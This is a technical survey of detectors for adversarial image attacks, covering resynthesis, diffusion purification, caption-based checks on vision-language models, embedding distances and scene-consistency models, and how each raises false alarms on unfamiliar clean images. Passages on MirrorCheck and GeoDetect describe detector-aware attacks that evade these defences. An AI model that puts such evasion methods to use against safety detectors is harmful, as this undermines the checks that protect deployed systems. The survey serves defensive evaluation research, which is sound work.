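A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel of an image. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, then ran the process in reverse:

x′ = G(S(x))

S is the segmentation network, and G is a generator that produces street scenes from segmentation maps. Each map contains the layout of the scene but no colours or textures, so the generator has to add them.

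Lis and colleagues used the mismatch between x and x′ to look for both unknown objects and attacks. If the segmentation network has no class for lost cargo on the road, it gives those pixels a wrong class and the generator draws something else there. A second network, the discrepancy network, then marks the area that differs. The researchers trained this network without any unknown objects by changing the class of randomly chosen objects in existing maps and redrawing the scenes from the altered maps.

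In their tests, an attack made the whole map wrong, so the redrawn street looked nothing like the photograph and a simpler comparison was enough. They summarised the edge directions in each image, measured the distance between the two summaries, and trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to decide from that distance whether the photograph had been attacked.

The first detector should therefore flag a clean photograph of sheep on a road and the second should pass it, although both rely on the same kind of mismatch. The attack detector was tested on clean and attacked frames from two driving datasets, but not on the photographs of unknown objects. Its results on those photographs might depend on the size of the unfamiliar area. One box on the road would spoil a small part of the redrawn scene and might leave the overall distance low, while deep snow could spoil most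 of the scene.

Known objects can cause false alarms too. The paper shows a fence and a dark sky that the discrepancy network flagged because they looked different from those in the training data. The generator is the likely weak point, since even a correct map only labels a region as fence, and the generator fills it with the kind of fence it has learned to draw. Lis and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining false positives would be distracting in a self-driving car.

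The attack detector did well on a second driving dataset, BDD100K. Its generator was trained on Cityscapes, a set of European street scenes, where AUROC was 98% to 100%. On BDD100K, AUROC was still 90% to 100%. This is encouraging, but each AUROC was measured on attacked and clean frames from the same dataset. If both clean and attacked frames scored higher on BDD100K than on Cityscapes, AUROC could stay just as high while a threshold set on Cityscapes and left unchanged flagged many clean BDD100K frames.

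A closely related method did much worse. In *This is not what I imagined*, Haldimann, Blum and colleagues (2019) also redrew street scenes from segmentation maps, and trained a network to find differences between the redrawn and original images. They tested it on 100 images containing boats or snow. The network had to find both unknown classes and segmentation errors. The best version had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, while a simple measure of the segmentation network's uncertainty reached 0.73.

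The researchers considered the number of false positives too high and attributed it to slight differences in brightness between the original and the redrawn image, which always triggered a detection, even when both images showed the same things. The comparison step caused this, though the generator was also unstable and produced low-resolution images. A segmentation map doesn't record how bright the scene was, so a clean photograph taken at dusk would be especially likely to cause a mismatch.

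### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to create images by removing noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean attacked images, in a method called DiffPure. It first adds noise to the incoming image:

x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · x + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ε

Here ε is random noise and t\* is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it to add. As t\* grows, α(t\*) shrinks, so the result contains less of the image and more noise. If α(t\*) is 0.9, for instance, the image keeps about 95% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. With colour values scaled from −1 to 1, that is about 40 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, much more than a perturbation of 8. In the main CIFAR-10 tests with a perturbation of 8, t\* was 0.1.

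The model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. Each step uses an estimate of ∇ log p_t(x), the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable given the training data. These steps distort an unfamiliar image because the model replaces any detail lost in the noise with detail typical of its training images. The hatching in a pencil drawing of a dog might come out as fur, or as a plain grey surface.

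Nie and colleagues derived a limit on the distance between an original clean image x and the purified image x̂, which holds with high probability:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^(2γ(t\*)) − 1) · C_δ + γ(t\*) · C_s

The first term is the size of the attack's perturbation. The quantity γ(t\*) grows with the amount of noise, and the two C terms don't depend on t\*. For a clean image the first term is zero, but the other two remain, so the guarantee allows the purifier to alter an image that nobody has attacked. More noise also gives it more room to do so. When the researchers raised t\* from 0.075 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under one kind of attack rose from 77.43% to 81.40%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.03% to 89.02%. (Later tests with stronger attacks found DiffPure much less robust than the original paper had reported.)

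Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals. With the standard sampling method, the distance from the original rose from about 1.1 before purification to 3.6 afterwards, and structural similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The purifier's random noise affected the output about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly found that diffusion purifiers make stronger structured changes to clean images than blurring or JPEG compression does.

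A detector that scores an image by its pixel distance from a purified copy could miss a faint perturbation, because most of that distance could come from the purifier's redrawing. Comparing the classifier's labels before and after purification may work better, provided purification doesn't change the labels of clean images.

### When purification changes the label of a clean image

A purifier used alone doesn't raise alarms, so it has no false positives in the usual sense. Its closest equivalent is a clean image whose label changes:

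c(P(x)) ≠ c(x)

Here c is the classifier and P the purifier. Researchers usually report clean accuracy instead, but accuracy can change little even when many labels change. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 clean images correctly, and purification makes 12 of those labels wrong and corrects 7 of the others. Accuracy falls by only 5 percentage points, although at least 19 labels have changed.

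A drop in accuracy gives a minimum for the share of images whose labels changed. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) tested DiffPure on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Accuracy on clean images was 81.66% without purification and 61.96% with it, so purification changed the labels of at least 19.7% of clean images, even though the images were familiar.

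Chen and Lu mainly argue that a pretrained diffusion model can do further harm that clean accuracy on the same dataset doesn't reveal. They trace this to a difference in training. Developers often train classifiers on altered images, such as ones with shifted colours or rotations, so that the classifiers learn to cope with such variation. They usually avoid these alterations when training diffusion models, which would otherwise generate unnatural pictures. As a result, the classifier can label some images that the diffusion model hasn't learned to generate. When the diffusion model is used as a purifier, it pushes these images towards the nearest ones of the kind it was trained on, and the classifier may no longer recognise them. Test images from the original dataset suit both models, so they don't expose the problem.

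To test this, Chen and Lu made ColoredImageNet by recolouring ImageNet photographs to match the colours of 20 other images, leaving the objects and their shapes unchanged. Accuracy fell about twice as much with three diffusion purifiers as with Chen and Lu's own purifier, which they had trained to turn attacked images back into the originals. Chen and Lu had an interest in their purifier doing well, but Nie and colleagues had themselves listed sensitivity to colour as a major limitation of DiffPure. Everyday images such as faded prints and photographs taken under coloured light could cause the same problem.

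Chen and Lu also used DiffPure to protect a classifier for one dataset with a diffusion model trained on another. The attackers in these tests didn't account for the purifier.

| Test images | Purifier trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no purifier | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 89.58% | 89.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.50% | 69.00% |
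| CIFAR-100 | no purifier | 81.66% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 61.98% | 61.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.00% | 40.00% |

The mismatched purifiers hardly lowered clean accuracy, but they gave much less protection against attacks than the matched ones. If purifiers always pulled unfamiliar images towards their own training data, the mismatched ones should have lowered clean accuracy more than the matched ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are similar collections of small photographs, so this result may not hold for sketches or X-rays. But it shows another way clean accuracy can mislead, because someone who tested only clean images would choose the mismatched purifier in both cases.

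*Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) also tests diffusion reconstruction across datasets, but uses the reconstruction error to find AI-generated images. Diffusion models tend to reconstruct diffusion-generated images more faithfully than real photographs, so a large error suggests that a picture is real. An attack detector that flags large reconstruction errors would therefore be more likely to flag a real photograph than a synthetic one. Neither this paper nor Chen and Lu's measures how often a diffusion-based attack detector flags clean images from a new domain.

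### Unfamiliar images that score as normal

Some generative models can calculate a probability density, p(x), for an image, often called its likelihood. A detector can then flag images with a low likelihood without redrawing them. Surprisingly, unfamiliar images can have high likelihoods and so cause few false alarms.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension:

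−log₂ p(x) / D

D is the number of colour values in the image, and a lower result means a higher likelihood. They did the same with a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and tested it on MNIST digits.

| Model trained on | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

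In both cases the model gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood. The difference between the CIFAR-10 images and the house numbers is about 1.1 bits for each of 3,072 colour values, or roughly 3,300 bits per image. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other types of generative model, and *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reported it for the same pairs of datasets.

An image can have high likelihood without being typical. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all random draws land about 55 units away from it. Nalisnick and colleagues give a related explanation for the house-number result, based on the location and variance of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. *WAIC, but Why?* proposes training several generative models and considering their uncertainty along with the likelihood.

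An attack detector with a likelihood threshold frozen on CIFAR-10 would have a very low false positive rate on clean house numbers. But a typical house number would score more than one bit per dimension below a typical CIFAR-10 image, and a perturbation would have to raise the score by most of that gap to be flagged. The detector could therefore miss nearly every attack on house numbers, which a test with only clean images wouldn't reveal.

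Reconstruction error can fail in the same way. Lis and colleagues found that autoencoders tended to produce a lower-quality copy of the input, whatever it showed. A simple line drawing on white paper might therefore be easier to copy than a busy photograph of a familiar street, and have a lower reconstruction error.

The direction of the error can also depend on which domain the model was trained on. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers instead, it didn't give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than the house numbers. A detector built on that model could flag many clean CIFAR-10 images, while one built on a model trained on CIFAR-10 would let the house numbers through.

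## Consistency checks through captions and language, and how they treat unfamiliar images

ContraNet redraws an image from a class label, so it can only draw the classes it was trained on. Captions can describe far more than those classes, so some detectors have a vision-language model describe the image and then check the description against the picture. Others compare the image with a fixed set of phrases, or check whether the objects in a scene usually appear together. Each of these checks can fail in a different way on an unfamiliar clean image.

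### From picture to caption and back

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, test a caption by turning it back into a picture.

1. The vision-language model that the detector protects, F, describes the incoming image: t = F(x).
2. A text-to-image generator, G, such as Stable Diffusion, draws a new picture from the description alone: x′ = G(t).
3. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Pictures with similar content should have embeddings that point in similar directions.
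4. The detector computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, z and z′, and raises an alarm if it is below a threshold τ:

S = (z · z′) / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖) < τ

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A low value is suspicious here, whereas in earlier examples a high score was.

If an attack makes the model describe a photograph of a dog as "a bowl of fruit", the generator produces an image of fruit, and the similarity between the embeddings of the two images falls.

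Fares and colleagues avoided the simpler method of using CLIP to compare the image with the caption directly, because earlier research had found that such models largely ignore word order. In their tests, this method had detection rates of 51% to 62%, while the basic version of MirrorCheck reached 66% to 98%. They also avoided pixel-based measures, because an image generated from even a good caption of a dog shows a different dog in a different pose.

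### Where an unusual clean image can fail

A caption leaves out most of a picture, and the generator has to invent the rest. For ordinary photographs, the invented details tend to be close enough. An unusual image can fail at any of three steps:

- The captioner may lack the words. A model that has seen few ultrasound scans might describe one as a black-and-white photograph of clouds, and the generator would then draw clouds.
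- The generator may be unable to draw what the caption describes. "A stained section of kidney tissue" could be an accurate caption and still produce a poor picture if the generator's training data had few microscope images.
- The encoder may place the image's style far from that of the generated picture. If the caption of a pencil sketch is "a dog sitting down", the generator will probably draw something like a photograph. The encoder may then respond more to the change of medium than to the shared subject.

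By Averly and Chao's standard, an alarm would be justified when the captioner fails, because the model's answer is wrong. When the generator or the encoder fails, the model has described the image correctly and the alarm is a mistake. The similarity is low in all three cases, so an evaluator has to read the captions to tell which kind of alarm it is.

### Similarities on familiar images

MirrorCheck raises quite a few false alarms even on familiar images. The table shows results for four captioning models, with the RN50 version of CLIP as the encoder. The attack is AttackVLM-T, a transfer attack meant to produce a caption of the attacker's choice.

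| Captioning model | Clean similarity, average | Clean similarity, lowest | Attacked similarity, average | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.720 | 0.241 | 0.414 | 91.7% | 8.5% |
| BLIP | 0.699 | 0.162 | 0.395 | 90.5% | 9.6% |
| BLIP-2 | 0.712 | 0.151 | 0.439 | 88.2% | 11.9% |
| Img2Prompt | 0.652 | 0.212 | 0.389 | 84.1% | 16.0% |

With BLIP, clean images had an average similarity of 0.699, but one had only 0.162, far below the average of 0.395 for attacked images. A second attack refines the perturbation by querying the model, and the lowest similarity among its images was 0.165. A threshold low enough to pass that clean image would therefore have missed every image from the second attack.

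Changing only the captioner, from UniDiffuser to Img2Prompt, nearly doubled the false positive rate from 8.5% to 16.0%, which suggests that captioning matters even for ordinary photographs. MirrorCheck can also protect a plain classifier by using the class label as the caption, but its accuracy was then only 72% to 86%. For one such classifier, with a single encoder, the average similarity was 0.543 for clean images and 0.507 for attacked ones.

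Across the encoders, FPR was mostly between about 8% and 24%, but it peaked at 63.6% for UniDiffuser with the ViT-B/32 encoder. In that case, the attacked images had a higher average similarity than the clean ones (0.807 against 0.750). Fares and colleagues warn that an encoder can mislead the detector if the attacker used it to make the perturbation. This may explain the result. Averaging the similarities from five encoders brought the FPR down to 13%.

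These rates depend on the threshold, which they set at the point on the ROC curve (TPR plotted against FPR for every possible threshold) where TPR minus FPR is largest. This rule gives equal weight to a percentage point of false alarms and a percentage point of missed attacks, which would suit a system in which half the images are attacked and both kinds of error do equal harm. If one image in 1,000 is attacked, the BLIP figures in the table give a precision of 0.9%.

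The rule also requires attacked images, so the false positive rate depends on the attack used for tuning. For UniDiffuser with the RN101 encoder, the rate was 8.8% with the transfer attack and 12.9% with the query-based attack. Fares and colleagues recommend recalibrating the threshold for each generator and encoder, but a threshold can also fail on new images even when the generator and encoder stay the same.

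### When the attacker knows about MirrorCheck

To get past MirrorCheck, an attacker must make the model give a wrong caption, and the picture generated from that caption must still resemble the attacked image. Fares and colleagues argue that these two goals conflict, since a very different caption should lead to a very different picture.

A randomised version of the detector is meant to make evasion harder. For each image, it picks a generator and a set of encoders at random and adds a little noise to the encoders' parameters, so an attacker can't be sure which combination will check the image.

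They then attacked this version themselves. A caption consists of separate words, which interrupts the calculation of how each pixel affects the final similarity, so they trained a small network on features from 34,000 clean ImageNet images to carry the captioner's internal signals directly to the generator. The attack also averaged over the detector's random choices.

The test used ten image-target pairs from ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Detection accuracy was close to 95% with three encoders at the two lower noise levels and above 98% with seven or more encoders. With only ten pairs, even a detector that caught every attack could have a true miss rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

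A further test with a different attack objective gave weaker results. When the attacker knew every encoder, accuracy without noise was 55% with one encoder and 75% with five. With noise, it was 50% and 85%. Guessing would achieve 50% on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, though Fares and colleagues say that accuracy "remains high" in this setting.

Evasion weakened the attack, lowering the similarity between the model's caption and the attacker's target caption from 0.73 for an ordinary transfer attack to between 0.60 and 0.67.

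### Clean images outside the benchmarks

The MirrorCheck experiments used clean images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10, a dataset from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, and COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. Fares and colleagues do not report a false positive rate for a separate set of clean OOD images. They varied the proportion of clean images from 50% to 99.9%, but this tests the effect of rarer attacks rather than unfamiliar clean images. *VALD* (2026), which presents a staged detector for vision-language models, also takes its clean test images from collections of captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr8k.

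In one argument for MirrorCheck, Fares and colleagues describe it as an autoencoder whose code is a sentence, since the captioner compresses the image and the generator rebuilds it. They cite research in which reconstruction error reliably identified samples from outside the training distribution, and argue that using this error to detect attacks is equally justified. If this reasoning holds, MirrorCheck should also falsely flag clean images from outside the training distribution.

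There is more direct evidence about the captioning step. Shalev, Shalev and Keshet (2022), in *A Baseline for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples in Image Captioning*, studied how captioners respond to unusual images. A captioner writes one word at a time and assigns a probability to each. Adding the logarithms gives the log-likelihood of the whole caption:

log P(caption | x) = Σ log P(wᵢ | x, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

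Here wᵢ is the caption's i-th word. Shalev and colleagues trained six captioners on COCO photographs and tested whether unusual images received less likely captions. The results below are for one of the six, ORT. A high AUROC means unusual images tended to get less likely captions. CIDEr measures how well captions agree with human-written ones, and captions made of random words scored 0.06.

| Images | AUROC | Caption quality (CIDEr) |
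|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COCO photographs | | 1.28 |
| Cartoon portraits | 0.986 | |
| Random noise | 0.985 | |
| Photographs with JPEG compression | 0.931 | 0.08 |
| Photographs with black and white specks | 0.924 | 0.16 |
| Photographs turned into cartoons | 0.836 | 0.38 |
| Photographs with added snow | 0.829 | 0.42 |
| Scenes containing unknown objects | 0.769 | |

Shalev and colleagues wanted to reject OOD images before a user saw a bad caption, so they counted these rejections as successes. With another captioner, Top-Down, a threshold that rejected 80% of the compressed photographs rejected fewer than 3% of the ordinary ones. If the same threshold were used to detect attacks, its false positive rate would be 80% on clean compressed photographs and under 3% on clean ordinary ones.

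Many of these alarms would at least point to a real problem, because the compression was so severe that the captions were hardly better than random words. MirrorCheck's generator would have had almost no correct information to work from, although nobody has measured how MirrorCheck scores these images.

The captioners gave nouns, verbs and adjectives lower probabilities on unusual images than on ordinary photographs, while words such as "the" and "in" were equally probable on both. Top-Down's AUROC for cartoon portraits was 0.980 when it searched for the most likely sentence, but 0.566, not much better than guessing, when it picked each word at random from the ten most likely candidates. The false positive rate of a detector based on caption likelihood could therefore change a lot with how the captioner chooses words, even if the images stay the same.

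These captioners learned from a fairly small set of photographs. Current vision-language models train on much larger and more varied collections, so they probably describe cartoons much better. They are more likely to make mistakes on specialised scans and instrument images than on cartoons.

### Profiles of responses to fixed prompts

The detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far introduced in October 2026 uses a CLIP-style model to measure how well an image matches each of 70 fixed text prompts. It needs neither a caption nor a generator. The prompts fall into seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The detector condenses the resulting list of 70 similarities, s(x), into 43 numbers. Most of these describe how strongly the image matches each category and whether one category dominates. The others come mainly from three further checks.

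One check uses a graph that links prompts with similar meanings. It adds up the squared differences between linked prompts:

E(x) = Σ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)², summed over linked pairs

Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. The total is high if, for example, an image matches "a dog" well but "a puppy" badly.

Another check computes residuals, which measure how unusual the responses within a category are compared with those of clean training images:

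Rₖ(x) = (sₖ − s̄ₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (sₖ − s̄ₖ)

For category k, sₖ is the image's list of responses, s̄ₖ is the average list for clean training images, and Σₖ is their covariance, which measures how much the responses vary and which ones rise and fall together. The detector uses the residuals of the two categories the image matches best.

The last check tests stability by measuring how much the responses change when the detector slightly shifts or blurs the image or changes its contrast. A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked images, then combines all 43 numbers into one score.

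The residuals are the likeliest source of false alarms in a new domain. If a new domain moves the average responses by δ and leaves their covariance unchanged, the average residual rises from n, the number of prompts in the category, to

n + δᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ δ

The increase depends heavily on the direction of the shift. For example, the responses to two prompts, "a dog" and "a puppy", might have a correlation of 0.95 on training photographs, with an average residual of 2 on familiar images. If pencil drawings raised both responses by one standard deviation, the average residual would rise by only about 1, but if they raised one and lowered the other by the same amount, it would rise by 40, because the two responses almost always rose and fell together in training. Vashagh and Razavi-Far reduce this sensitivity by adjusting the covariance with a technique called shrinkage. In its usual form and at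 their setting, shrinkage would cut the increase of 40 to about 8.

A larger residual doesn't necessarily trigger an alarm, since the network also uses the other features. In a test on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks, the residuals added little. The full detector caught 92.85% of attacks at an FPR of 5%, and a version without the residuals and one minor feature caught 92.20%. If the residuals caused many false alarms on drawings, removing them might lower the detection rate only slightly. Adding stability to the category features alone raised the detection rate much more, from 74.10% to 88.25%. But stability could also cause false alarms, since a slight blur may alter fine pencil hatching more than it alters a smooth photograph.

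Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, three collections of small photographs. They also trained it on PGD attacks alone and tested it on four other attacks, including one that bends the image instead of changing its colours. AUROC ranged from 90.1% to 99.8%, so the detector had learned more than the traces of a single attack.

The clean images in these cross-attack tests still came from the same dataset as the training images, which is the kind of weakness Axelsson suspected in the DARPA evaluation. Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave real-world distribution shifts to future work. They did test attacks that took the detector into account, and the detector's average AUROC was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10.

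### Distance from clean embeddings

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, skip the prompts and measure how far an image's embedding is from those of clean reference images. The simplest of their four measures is the average distance to the k nearest references:

d(z) = (1/k) Σ ‖z − zⱼ‖

Another estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, a quantity called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

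They give a proof that attacked embeddings are farther, on average, from a random clean embedding than clean ones are. The proof assumes that clean embeddings lie within some distance α of a common surface and that attacked ones lie more than 3α from it. It therefore may not apply to a clean image from a new domain, whose embedding might also be far from the surface.

With one version of CLIP, the nearest-neighbour measure had an AUROC of at least 99.65% on each of five image collections. However, the clean reference images came from the same collection as the test images. The detector compared food images with other food images, for instance, and was never tested on satellite images with holiday photos as references.

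Wan and Yang adapted the LID version and set its threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.5% on ImageNet photographs. At that threshold, it flagged 56.95% of clean satellite images from the EuroSAT dataset, but only 2.0% of food photographs and 0.9% of textures. The same detector's false positive rate can therefore rise slightly or sharply, depending on the new domain.

GeoDetect also became much weaker when the attacker took it into account. In an image-retrieval test with CLIP's ViT version on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the AUROC fell from 100% to 61% for the nearest-neighbour measure and from 99% to 32% for LID. The 32% means that LID usually scored attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

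### Objects that seldom appear together

Language can also help check whether a scene makes sense. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced SCENE-BERT, which detects adversarial attacks on systems that find and label several objects in a picture.

The detector divides the picture into a grid of three by three cells and writes a kind of sentence, in which each word combines an object's label with its cell, such as "bus, centre left". The researchers trained a language model on sentences made from the correct labels of clean images. To check a new image, the detector hides each object in turn and has the language model predict it from the others. If rᵢ is the model's confidence in the object that was actually there, the consistency of the whole image is the lowest of these values:

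c = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

A low value raises an alarm. If an attack changes the label of one bird in a flock to "dining table", the other birds make that label very unlikely.

On PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 kinds of object, SCENE-BERT had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting attacks that changed an object's label when Faster R-CNN labelled the objects. On COCO, which has 80 kinds, the AUROC was 0.84. Attacks that hid an object were harder to detect, with AUROCs of 0.74 on PASCAL VOC and 0.55 on COCO, since a crowd with one person missing is still a normal scene. SCENE-BERT also missed some changed labels that suited the scene, such as a person relabelled as a horse beside another person.

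SCENE-BERT's input contains only labels and positions. If the labelling system correctly identifies the rider and horse in a cartoon, the cartoon gets the same score as a photograph with the same layout. An unusual style should therefore cause fewer false alarms than it might in MirrorCheck, as long as the labels are correct.

An ordinary photograph of an unusual scene is a bigger problem. Yin and colleagues show a clean picture of a boat and a cow that SCENE-BERT flagged as an attack. Both objects are familiar, but the combination was rare or absent in the training data. The researchers call this a fundamental limitation of their approach, which may report a harmless scene as an attack if its training data contained nothing similar.

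They reply that a larger training set, perhaps including ordinary written text, would reduce these false positives. They add that attackers would find it harder to make changes that suit the scene, and that such changes would tend to do less harm. Mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign, for example, may not cause an accident. These last two points are about missed attacks, so they don't help with false positives like the boat and the cow.

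More training data should help with harmless scenes that are common in the world but missing from the dataset. The language model may also generalise from similar scenes, so the training data needn't include all 258,840 possible pairs of different words (80 kinds of object and nine cells give 720 words). But some harmless scenes, such as a boat beside a cow, really are rare, and a better language model would still correctly give them a low probability. More data can't correct the mistake of treating an improbable scene as an attacked one.

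Using the lowest confidence also makes false alarms more likely on crowded pictures. COCO images contain 7.7 objects on average. If each object in a clean picture of eight objects had an independent 2% chance of seeming out of place, SCENE-BERT would flag about 15% of such pictures.

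## Choosing the domains and the images

In Wan and Yang's tests, the same detector flagged 57% of clean satellite images but fewer than 1% of clean textures. Someone who had tried only the textures would have thought it almost free of false alarms. Because the choice of domains can decide the result, evaluators should make it before they see any scores, in this order:

1. Write down where the defence will work and what kinds of images people will send it.
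2. List the data behind each part of the system, including the threshold.
3. Choose domains at increasing distances from those data.
4. Put some domains aside until the detector and its threshold are final.
5. Prepare clean and attacked versions of the same images in every domain.

### Where the defence will work

Some types of image may never reach a given system, such as cartoons at a hospital or X-rays in a shop's photo search. An operator who keeps past uploads can find out which types do arrive by sorting a random sample. The sample has to be fairly large, because rare types can cause most of the false alarms. A type that makes up 0.5% of uploads has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 200, but less than a 1% chance with a sample of 1,000.

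### What each part of the system has seen

An image can be out-of-distribution for one part of a system but not for another if the parts were trained on different data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and graphics, make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, a set of captioned web images of the kind used to train CLIP-style models, compared with at least about 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. CLIP did noticeably worse on renditions when it was trained only on web photographs.

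The same effect appears in medical images. *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP with BioMedCLIP, a similar model trained on biomedical images and text, on the same COVID-19 chest X-rays. CLIP labelled 6.39% of them correctly, and BioMedCLIP labelled 72.53% correctly.

Suppose a system combines an ImageNet classifier with a detector like MirrorCheck, which generates an image from the classifier's label and compares it with the input image.

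| Part | Data behind it | Sketch of a dog | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | ImageNet photographs | mostly unfamiliar | unfamiliar |
| Text-to-image generator | captioned web images | familiar | mostly unfamiliar |
| Image encoder | captioned web images | familiar | mostly unfamiliar |
| Threshold | ordinary photographs | unfamiliar | unfamiliar |

The threshold is easy to overlook. If it is set on photographs, it could flag many sketches even if the generator and encoder both handle sketches well, because sketches may have slightly lower similarities than photographs.

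Mild shifts can also harm broadly pretrained models. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, adapted CLIP models to new tasks and then tested them on shifted images. Even small shifts of a kind rare in CLIP's pretraining data hurt these models disproportionately compared with models trained from scratch.

### Domains at increasing distance

*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a useful guide for choosing domains. It collects images of COCO's 80 kinds of object in six styles and orders the styles by how much colour, texture and shape each keeps. It tests object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. The scores below are for one detector, Faster R-CNN, and are out of 100.

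| Style | Clean images | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COCO photographs | | 37.4 |
| Bad weather | 961 | 25.1 |
| Paintings | 954 | 23.3 |
| Handmade objects, such as origami and toys | 961 | 16.3 |
| Cartoons | 1,996 | 13.9 |
| Tattoos | 918 | 10.1 |
| Sketches | 992 | 9.8 |

The score falls at every step, so in this case the researchers' judgement of distance matched the model's difficulty.

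In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) used three measures of distance: difficulty, a search of the training collection for similar images, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of two collections' features. They found that ImageNet-C, a widely used set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, is no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web images, because the web contains many blurred and compressed pictures. Its FID from the LAION web images was about 40. LAION-C, which they made with six artificial distortions such as mosaics and bent vertical strips, had an FID of about 70.

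FID values are comparable only if they use the same encoder and the same reference images, so COCO-O's FID of 132 from ordinary COCO photographs doesn't show that it is further out of distribution than LAION-C. Images further from the training data also aren't necessarily more relevant. People upload blurred photographs every day but rarely upload ones cut into bent strips, so ImageNet-C can still be the better test for a photo site's model.

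Distance alone also does not predict how a detector will react. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) compared restyled images of familiar classes with photographs of new classes at similar distances from ImageNet. The modern OOD detectors they tested reacted more strongly to the change of style, so a test set needs both kinds of shift.

The evaluation also needs several strengths of the same shift. Li, Hong and colleagues added ten levels of noise to handwritten digits and selected the models that did best at the fourth level. At the fifth, these models' average accuracy was more than 10% lower. Similarly, a detector that accepts lightly compressed photographs could start flagging them when the compression is slightly stronger.

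### What existing collections can test

Most collections of unusual images contain no attacks. Two benchmarks that do are BROAD (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023, *Expecting The Unexpected*) and OODRobustBench (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *OODRobustBench*). In the last column, "not scored" means the collection measures how well a model labels or finds objects and has no rule about rejecting images.

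| Collection | Unusual images | Attacked images | Rejecting a clean unusual image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 2,000 new photographs of CIFAR-10's classes | none | not scored |
| ImageNet-C | photographs with 15 corruptions at five strengths | none | not scored |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 renditions in 200 classes | none | not scored |
| ImageNet-Sketch | about 50,000 sketches in 1,000 classes | none | not scored |
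| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong | none | not scored |
| COCO-O | 6,782 images in six styles | none | not scored |
| ImageNet-O | images meant to lie outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes | none | correct |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,807 images from 637 other classes | none | correct |
| OpenOOD v1.5, standard | several sets of unknown classes | none | correct |
| OpenOOD v1.5, full-spectrum | the same, plus corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes | none | correct for unknown classes, wrong for known ones |
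| BROAD | unknown classes, corrupted and computer-generated images, and pictures with several labels | attacked ImageNet photographs | correct |
| OODRobustBench | corrupted, restyled and newly collected images | attacked versions of them | not scored |

CIFAR-10.1 comes from the same source as CIFAR-10, so it tests whether a very mild shift is enough to raise false alarms. ImageNet-A contains only clean images, even though the "A" stands for "adversarial". They are unaltered photographs, selected because they fooled a group of classifiers.

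A different problem with ImageNet-O is that it includes pictures of pastry dough, although "dough" is an ImageNet class. The ImageNet-OOD team removed classes that overlapped with ImageNet's, then spent 20 hours choosing from the rest by hand and another six checking for mislabelled images. They took the images from the larger collection that ImageNet comes from, which keeps covariate shift small. If an attack detector flags many of these images, unfamiliar content is the likely cause.

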